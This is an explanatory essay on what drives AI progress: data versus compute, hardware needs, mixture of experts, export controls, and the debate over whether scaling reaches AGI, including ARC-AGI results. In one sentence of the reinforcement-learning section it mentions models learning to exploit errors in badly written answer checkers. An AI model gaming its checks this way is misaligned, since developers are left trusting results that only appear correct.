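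The benchmarks matter at least as much. One dataset, the Pile, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions and computer code. It did much worse in these tests than the older OpenWebText, probably because multiple-choice questions in ordinary English cover little of what it contains. The Pile might do better than OpenWebText on a programming test. The dataset comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite also has mixed results. Its creators claimed a tenfold gain, which is close to the twelvefold figure here, but most of the datasets differed far less.

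Patel and Han doubt that their result describes the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large one can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Many improvements to models, by contrast, save no compute in a small run because their purpose is to keep a huge run from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a sixty-thousandth of what Chinchilla used, needs little stabilising, so an experiment of this size will show almost no benefit from such improvements.

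The result also doesn't necessarily account for the past progress that Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained. They were trying to explain a fall in loss on fixed collections of text, and filtering may help a model answer exam questions without making it much better at predicting those texts.

The data argument extends to reinforcement learning. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) calls the success of reinforcement learning in language models substantially a data breakthrough, because base models had become good enough to earn some reward on hard tasks. One can also regard reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. The model writes thousands of solutions that scraping the internet would not have supplied, a program identifies the correct ones, and the model learns from the result.

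Data and compute are therefore less separate as explanations for recent gains than they first appear. If a developer has to run a model a hundred times to get one useful example, producing the data takes a lot of compute. People still have to write the tasks and the programs that check the answers, and if a checker is badly written, the model learns to exploit its errors. Better data of this kind depends on labour, compute and a good algorithm.

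Patel and Han's distinction is more useful for asking what could run out. Most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same public archive of web pages, so developers can gain only so much by selecting more carefully. Patel and Han didn't test whether text written by models can replace new human text. If it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, though they say they have no particular reason to think it will. OpenAI's figures, published about two months later, show no stall so far, at least in predicting its own code.

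## How much hardware does a leading model need?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some among the most capable in the world when they came out. Kaplan disclosed this in December 2026 and wrote that the growth in capabilities in recent years had come mainly from better algorithms. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a leading developer uses only a small part of the computing it pays for to train the models it releases.

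A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs little hardware by current standards. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 H100s would finish the run in 90 days. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million. According to leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips, each about a third as fast as an H100. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would therefore need roughly four times the computing capacity used for GPT-4.

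However, Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. But Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about training compute, replied in the thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that a larger run, which Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov also suspects that one of the smaller models, Opus 4.8, learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own training compute excludes some of the computing that contributed to its performance.

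Other developers may also need more compute for the same result. McCandlish can't see their figures but believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, IT之家 reported. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, points out that Anthropic hasn't published which algorithms brought which gains. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the efficiency came from better data, for example.

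### Why spending keeps rising

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, about tripling each year. The $140 million run would account for only 1.4% of Anthropic's spending that quarter, so most of the money must go elsewhere.

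The best public breakdown of compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that the company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. Serving users accounted for under a third of compute spending in 2024, and that share has since grown if the 2025 estimate of 44% is comparable.

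AI systems now do some of the experimenting, which itself uses compute. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Reinforcement learning also requires compute for experiments. A released model's compute total includes its own practice attempts, but not the trial runs researchers used to choose tasks and settings.

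Serving users has become more expensive because people give models longer jobs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the institute raised the token limit from one million to ten million, and newer models gained more than older ones.

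A model that uses 37 billion parameters on each token needs about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to process a billion tokens, if each token takes a full pass through the network. About 1.4 million week-long jobs of that size would use as much compute as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with a few million regular customers could reach that total quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Much of the growth in computing probably comes from customer demand and is therefore weak evidence of how much computing a better model needs.

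### What could stop the growth

Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. A group with a quarter of the supply can at most quadruple its share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that after that, the group's growth depends on how quickly the industry makes chips, and that yearly investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

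Electricity is another limit. Including cooling and the rest of the server, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 45 megawatts. A whole company needs far more, and one commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates Anthropic's access to Google's chips alone at about a gigawatt in 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Power plants and grid connections are hard to build at that pace.

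Fortune reports that Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company also had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The commitments will be easier to meet if revenue keeps growing quickly, but very hard to meet if growth stops.

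### Using only part of the network

These limits give developers a strong reason to get more out of each chip. One of the most important techniques is mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token.

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward blocks. In a mixture of experts, designers replace each of these blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router. The router scores every expert for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts and uses eight for each token, plus one that every token passes through. Training determines which tokens each expert processes,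 and the division rarely matches human subjects such as law or chemistry.

If a few experts happen to do well early in training, the router sends them more tokens, so they improve faster and receive even more. Meanwhile, the chips that hold the other experts do little work. DeepSeek's engineers corrected for this throughout training by making overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underused ones slightly more likely.

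Developers have used the technique to run models on a smaller and smaller share of their parameters. Another commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that GPT-4 used about one parameter in eight on each token, while Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used about one in 30. DeepSeek-V3 used one in 18.

Mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory, because the router might send the next token to any of the experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight H100s can hold. The chips also have to fetch the parameters from memory before calculating with them. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a company can spread this work across many users by producing tokens for them at the same time. Serving each user separately could cost a thousand times as much.

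On H100s with 8-bit numbers, a dense model of DeepSeek-V3's size needs to serve about 300 users at once before the calculation takes as long as fetching the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 5,000, because it does a small fraction of the calculation but, with many users, still has to fetch nearly all the parameters. A company with a popular product can easily keep that many requests running together, but a university that downloads the same model for a few dozen people will leave most of its chips' speed unused.

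### Smaller memories and rougher numbers

Long conversations cause another memory problem. A transformer uses all the earlier tokens to generate the next one, so the system stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token in every layer. The model uses the first list, the "key", to calculate how relevant the token is. The second, the "value", holds the information the token contributes. Engineers call this store the KV cache.

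DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. A standard cache would hold 128 numbers per head for the key and 128 for the value. At two bytes per number, that is about 4 megabytes per token, so one user's conversation of 100,000 tokens would take 400 gigabytes, the memory of five H100s. DeepSeek instead trained the model to compress each token to 576 numbers per layer and recover the keys and values from those. This shrinks the cache for the same conversation 57-fold, to about 7 gigabytes. The compression hardly changes the FLOP needed for pretraining, but long reasoning needs much less hardware, both when serving users and during the practice attempts in reinforcement learning.

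DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the memory, and an H100 can multiply them about twice as fast, but they are less precise. A common 8-bit format has only eight steps between one power of two and the next, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6%. To limit the error, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that an extreme value affected only its own block, and added up the products at higher precision. In its tests, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

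Lower precision lets a chip do more FLOP per second but doesn't reduce the number a training run needs, so two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP can need quite different amounts of hardware. In backslashN's thread, Nesov notes that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, compared with the usual factor of two. A developer who gets 8-bit training to work therefore gains more from these chips than one who doesn't.

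### How much did DeepSeek-V3 save?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives enough detail to calculate the training compute. The model used 37 billion parameters on each of 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a thirtieth of 10²⁶.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
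| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Imaginary dense model of the same total size | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The imaginary dense model, with 671 billion parameters, would have taken 18 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but it would almost certainly have performed better too. The compute-equivalent gain from mixture of experts depends on how much compute a dense model would need to match DeepSeek-V3's performance. A much smaller model would be enough, so the gain is less than 18. Some developers use a rule of thumb that a mixture of experts is about as good as a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of the active and total parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, that is √(37 × 671), or about 158 billion. Training a dense model of that size on the same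 data would take 4.3 times DeepSeek-V3's compute. The rule is crude, but the result lies between the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed and the more than sevenfold gain that *Towards Greater Leverage* predicts for an even sparser model.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with a real dense model, Llama 3.1 405B, gives a larger compute saving. DeepSeek-V3's base version beat Llama on coding and mathematics tests with about a twelfth of the training compute. But DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later and used different data, so the difference can't all be due to mixture of experts.

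The best-known figure for DeepSeek-V3 is its low training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training took about two months on 2,048 chips. According to the technical report, the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning the chips. The 2,048 chips would have cost around $60 million at about $30,000 each, a typical price at the time. DeepSeek also trained the model partly on reasoning examples from another of its models, and the total doesn't include the cost of training that model.

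So $5.6 million is roughly the cost of repeating the final run for someone who already has the design, the data, the code and a cluster to rent. Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure also covers only the final run. To train a leading Claude model, a rival with 32,000 H100s would also need to know what Anthropic learned from its experiments.

### Do efficient methods let others catch up?

The developers of open-weight models are not far behind. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a three-month lag corresponds to a factor of only 1.8 in effective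 compute, and a six-month lag to a factor of 3.2.

These numbers probably understate how far behind the followers are. Raschka compared models that anyone can use, and leading laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity. Even so, a half-year gap is small if the leaders' advantage is supposed to come from having far more chips.

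Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is one reason followers can keep up. At $15 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a developer could buy ten billion tokens of a leading model's answers for $150,000. That is less than a thousandth of the text DeepSeek-V3 learned from, so it can't replace pretraining. But the answers could be very useful afterwards as examples of good reasoning or well-written code, and the follower saves the compute the leader used to find out how to produce them. The follower can't get ahead this way, and the leader can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts.

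Leading companies act as if their methods were worth protecting. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how fast its models were improving, then removed much of the material from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that revealing what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Such a roadmap would be of little use to rivals if chips were all they lacked.

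Some companies have had the opposite problem, with plenty of chips but no leading model. xAI built two gigantic data centres in record time. By May 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), it couldn't use the first and was handing it to Anthropic. The same article says that Meta had spent billions without producing a cutting-edge general-purpose model, and blames dysfunction and changes of leadership. These cases show that money and hardware aren't sufficient, though they may still be necessary. The article names no leading company that has tried to do without them.

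### What happens when a developer loses its chips?

US export controls come closer to testing whether good algorithms can make up for missing hardware. If they can, cutting off a skilled developer's chips should slow it down only a little.

DeepSeek's V3 seemed to be early evidence in favour of algorithms, but the restriction on its hardware was fairly mild. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US rules. The H800 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek had thousands of them. The connections between H800s are slower, so DeepSeek's engineers rewrote much of their software to keep the chips calculating while data moved between them.

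The newest controls could hurt more. Chinese laboratories have been able to rent time on Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026 the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

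Moonshot makes the world's strongest open-weight model, so presumably it doesn't lack good algorithms. If it really expects to take twice as long without those chips, hardware limits even a very efficient developer. However, this is only a forecast from anonymous sources. We also can't tell from a longer gap between releases how much worse each model would be. And the US is restricting distillation at about the same time, so if Moonshot does fall behind, it will be hard to say which restriction was responsible.

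In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese developers' models months behind American ones. Qian also warns against mistaking resources for capability, a warning that applies to both countries.

### Will the leaders' advantage shrink?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders, even if the leaders' compute keeps growing faster. They reason that scaling laws have diminishing returns, so a large advantage in compute matters less as everyone's models approach the lowest possible loss.

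Suppose two developers start with the same reducible loss. The leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's threefold, and reducible loss falls as a power of effective compute, with the exponent of 0.154 from the original Chinchilla fit. After four years the leader has 24% of its original reducible loss left and the follower has 51%. The gap peaks at that point, at 27 percentage points. It shrinks to 16 points after ten years and 3 after twenty, even though the leader then has about 30 billion times as much effective compute as the follower.

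On these assumptions, models trained on small budgets eventually catch up with the leader, but slowly. The gap in loss widens for four years, and after ten it is still more than half its maximum. If AGI arrives within a decade, as Legg and many others expect, the leader will still have a large advantage. The argument is therefore more useful for predicting how widely AI will eventually spread than who will build AGI first.

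This argument also depends on loss being a fair measure of what matters. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson offer benchmark data and theoretical reasons for thinking it is. But OpenAI expects each small reduction in loss to bring a larger gain in intelligence near the limit. If so, the gap in ability may not shrink with the gap in loss. Loss is an even worse measure for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can raise their ability with hardly any change in pretraining loss. A leader can also give its models more time on each problem and run more of them at once. Even a small advantage may be worth a lot in cybersecurity or business, where it matters who is better.

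In Gundlach's experiments, some algorithms helped more as training compute grew, which is another reason to expect the leaders to stay ahead. If that pattern continues, a small developer who learns of a new method will gain less from it than a large one.

The argument is strongest for abilities that only need to meet a fixed standard. A company whose model already does its accounts correctly would gain little in that work from a rival model that can prove new theorems. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, roughly an eighth of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Many universities and medium-sized companies could then afford to train such a model, if someone had published the method.

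## Why do some researchers think scaling current models will not reach AGI?

Several prominent researchers think present methods can't reach AGI, in which case more chips and cheaper training won't bring it closer. Some object to what language models learn from, and others to how they learn. Developers now scale up reinforcement learning and test-time compute as well as pretraining, so an objection to pretraining alone may not apply to today's systems.

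### The survey behind the 76% figure

In a survey published in March 2025, 76% of those who answered thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran the survey for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses. It invited its own community to take part rather than drawing a random sample. About a fifth of the respondents were students. Two-thirds of all respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research, so staff at the leading AI companies, who know most about unreleased results but also have a financial interest in scaling, made up at most a fifth.

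Respondents could also skip topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% is therefore a share of the people who answered about AGI, but TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* applied it to all 475 respondents. TechSpot also said the question was about adding computing power and data to current models, but the survey's wording was "scaling up current AI approaches", which could include reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

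Reasoning models were at most a few months old when people answered the survey. Their answers are decent evidence of what researchers, most of them academics, believed at the time, but they don't show what those researchers would think of the systems of late 2026.

### Can a model learn about the world from text?

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model. In an April 2026 lecture, he called current AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He uses "world model" to mean a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. An agent with such a model can try out several plans before it acts. LeCun argues that a system trained to predict words can't do this, which makes it a poor and possibly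 dangerous basis for agents.

He supports the argument with a calculation that he explained to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries roughly one byte a second. Over those hours the two eyes deliver about 10¹⁴ bytes, which is about as much as all the text used to pretrain a large model. A person would need some 400,000 years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. (Gamble's firm is an investor in LeCun's company, AMI Labs.)

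Counting raw bytes overstates how much a child learns from seeing, because one moment's image is nearly the same as the next. A more serious objection, which Patel raises in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is that blind people receive almost none of this data, yet their general intelligence is the same as everyone else's. LeCun could answer that a blind child still touches things, moves around and finds out what happens, but then the number of bytes from the eyes matters much less.

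Researchers also dispute the claim that language models have no world model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested and reviews studies on both sides, most of them about spatial understanding. LeCun himself makes an exception for mathematics and programming, where he thinks reasoning consists more or less of manipulating symbols.

### Learning from what happens

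Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", has a different objection to language models. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they learn what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen next. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, but a language model doesn't change when a user responds unexpectedly. In Sutton's view, the model has no goal in a conversation, so no reply is right or wrong and it has nothing to check its replies against.

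Patel objected that models trained on mathematics problems do have the goal of solving them. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a machine can calculate the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the world. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to long programming jobs, in which a model runs its code, finds the errors and tries again. The criticism that models lack a goal is fair for pretraining but hardly applies to the finished products.

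Sutton's stronger argument is that a model's parameters stay fixed after release, whereas a person who joins a company gets better at the job for months or years. Researchers call this ability continual learning. The usual reply is that models do learn within a prompt. A model can often apply a new rule after seeing a few examples, and it can abandon a failed approach halfway through a proof. But it loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless something stores it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that continual learning can be a property of the whole system and doesn't require the model itself to keep changing. For example, the software around a model could save notes and supply them again the next day.

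Sutton doesn't think this is enough. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed describe the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any mind. On this view, an agent can only ever have a rough approximation of the world and has to keep adjusting it to whichever part of the world it is in. Sutton therefore calls synthetic training data a big mistake, because a program that generates data is a tiny world. Javed gives the example of a drone that should navigate by echolocation, like a bat. An expert would have to work out how such a drone should fly before anyone could write useful synthetic data for it.

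The interviewer pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to build the simulator and then correct it each time the real car behaved differently. His answer shows that the method takes a lot of human labour, but not that it fails. A company may pay for that labour if the job is common enough.

### Two hundred million words

People also learn from much less data than language models do. Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If a token counts as a word, DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion words, about 74,000 times as many as a person takes in by adulthood. For the largest training sets, the ratio is several hundred thousand.

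The comparison may be unfair because evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network, at about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Ilya Sutskever gave Patel another answer in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and their ancestors did neither. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. Even if evolution supplied it, AI developers would still have to find something like it, as the critics argue.

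Data from the other senses narrows the gap but does not close it. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and they are just as intelligent. Patel and LeCun therefore disagree about what the problem is. LeCun calculates that a child gets as much data as a language model, but of a better kind, so his remedy is richer data and an architecture that can use it. Patel thinks the child learns from far less data and that models need a better learning algorithm.

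A believer in scaling might hope that larger models will close the gap, since they learn more from each token. The Chinchilla formula suggests a limit. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's finite size added 0.082 to its loss and its finite data added 0.075. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could rise to 0.157 before it did worse than Chinchilla. That term is proportional to D^−0.366, where D is the number of training tokens, so the model could manage with less data by a factor of

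(0.157 / 0.075)^(1/0.366) ≈ 7.5

It would still need about 190 billion tokens, more than 900 times what a person hears or reads. The formula describes one training recipe. A different recipe might use data far better, but that improvement would come from the recipe rather than from size.

This inefficiency matters more where data is scarce. A model has to read most of the world's public code to become a good programmer, but that may not matter, because its developer trains it once and can spread the cost over billions of conversations. In robotics, by contrast, Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work.

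### Good at the test, worse at the job

Sutskever considers the amount of data less fundamental than how well models generalise, or cope with situations unlike those they trained on. He says they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, partly because developers choose reinforcement learning tasks similar to the benchmarks they want to do well on. This could explain why a model that scores very well on hard tests might fix one bug by introducing another, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

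Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a similar complaint long before language models existed. In one of his early examples, a small neural network learned to copy binary numbers from training examples that all ended in 0. When given 1111, it answered 1110. Current models have no trouble with that task. Marcus argues that a network can look as if it has learned a rule when it has only learned a pattern that holds in its training data, and that more data of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

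Sutskever's "age of research" follows from this diagnosis. He says companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, since more data and compute reliably gave a better model. But text for pretraining is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though he is sure it would make a difference. He sees people as proof that a better principle of learning exists, but declines to describe his ideas in public. He also says human neurons may do more calculation than people think, which would help the other side because our efficient learning might then depend on a great deal of computing power.

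LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton all have companies that would benefit if they are right. LeCun's has raised more than $1 billion and Sutskever's $3 billion. The executives who defend scaling have even more money at stake, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence by itself.

### Expecting one more breakthrough

Demis Hassabis accepts part of this criticism, since he expects AGI to need new ideas as well as more scale. Unlike LeCun, he thinks the field is on the right path, and the two also disagree about what the goal should be. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that people aren't generally intelligent. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, plays badly by a computer's standards. Hassabis has replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal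 intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of any of these. They would judge an AI system by how quickly it learns new tasks and how many it can learn. The dispute is partly about words, but a model with fixed parameters is much further from a goal defined by learning than from one defined by performance.

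Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, seemed to move closer to the critics in 2026. He bet that researchers would find another architecture "as big of a gain" over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, presents this as an admission that AGI requires such a discovery, and notes that fourteen months earlier Altman had said OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman predicts a large gain without saying that AGI is impossible without one. Marcus also believes data centres are a bad investment, but such a discovery wouldn't necessarily make them one. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and a successor's advantage over the transformer might too.

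### What the ARC tests measured

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skills, given what it already knew. Skill alone is a poor measure, because a developer can produce it by giving a system enough practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It has built a series of tests around this idea.

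In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the aim. The score depends on how many actions the player takes on each level compared with a human baseline, so a player who finishes a game by trial and error can still get a low score.

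| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% standard setup, 99.9% adapted setup |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% standard setup, 100% adapted setup |

The early results supported the critics. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest test, reports that scaling up pretraining was never enough to solve ARC-AGI-1, and that even the base models of March 2026 did poorly on it. Scores rose only when developers trained models to reason at length.

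Models may since have become too familiar with ARC-AGI-2. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the successes. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual number code for colours in its reasoning, although the testers hadn't mentioned the code or the name of the test. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of official scores, also suggests that familiarity helps. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Several large models scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so size may still matter a great deal for learning something unfamiliar, though the large and small models differ in more than size.

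ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make the test harder to cram for. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. That makes the jump in scores from under 1% to nearly 100% in about four months more impressive. Part of the jump came from better memory between turns. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra kept only the notes it wrote. In the adapted one, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations, which raised the best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet had already said of an earlier OpenAI model that such settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test.

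With the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by members of the public who completed it, not by expert players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

### How much of the criticism survives?

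Astra worked out unfamiliar rules faster than most people without any change to its parameters. This is good evidence for Sutton's critics, who had said that learning within a prompt could do much of what he wanted from continual learning. Astra also wrote down a compact set of rules for each game and used them to plan. When the testers let it run code, it built simulations of some games and compared its predictions with what happened. LeCun's claim that language models are completely incapable of predicting the consequences of their actions is therefore too strong. He could still say that a grid game with fixed rules is closer to mathematics, which he exempts from his claim, than to a physical setting such as a kitchen.

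The comparison with how much data a child needs holds up better. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes inside a game, not the trillions of tokens a model has read beforehand. The results show that a model can learn certain things quickly after very expensive training, but not that the training has become more like a child's.

AI proofs of famous open problems, such as OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, make it hard to argue that these models only repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence against the arguments of LeCun and Sutton, who both treat mathematics as different from other fields. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models succeed where the base model knows the subject well and a program can check the answer. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, so the proofs are consistent with that account too.

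None of these systems came from scaling pretraining alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Critics can therefore attribute the results to new ideas such as reasoning training, but if they count every successful addition as a departure from scaling, no result could prove them wrong. More specific predictions have done worse. The prediction that transformers would fail at unfamiliar puzzles until a new architecture replaced them was wrong.

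OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, and points out that the games in its ARC-AGI-3 test have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of general intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

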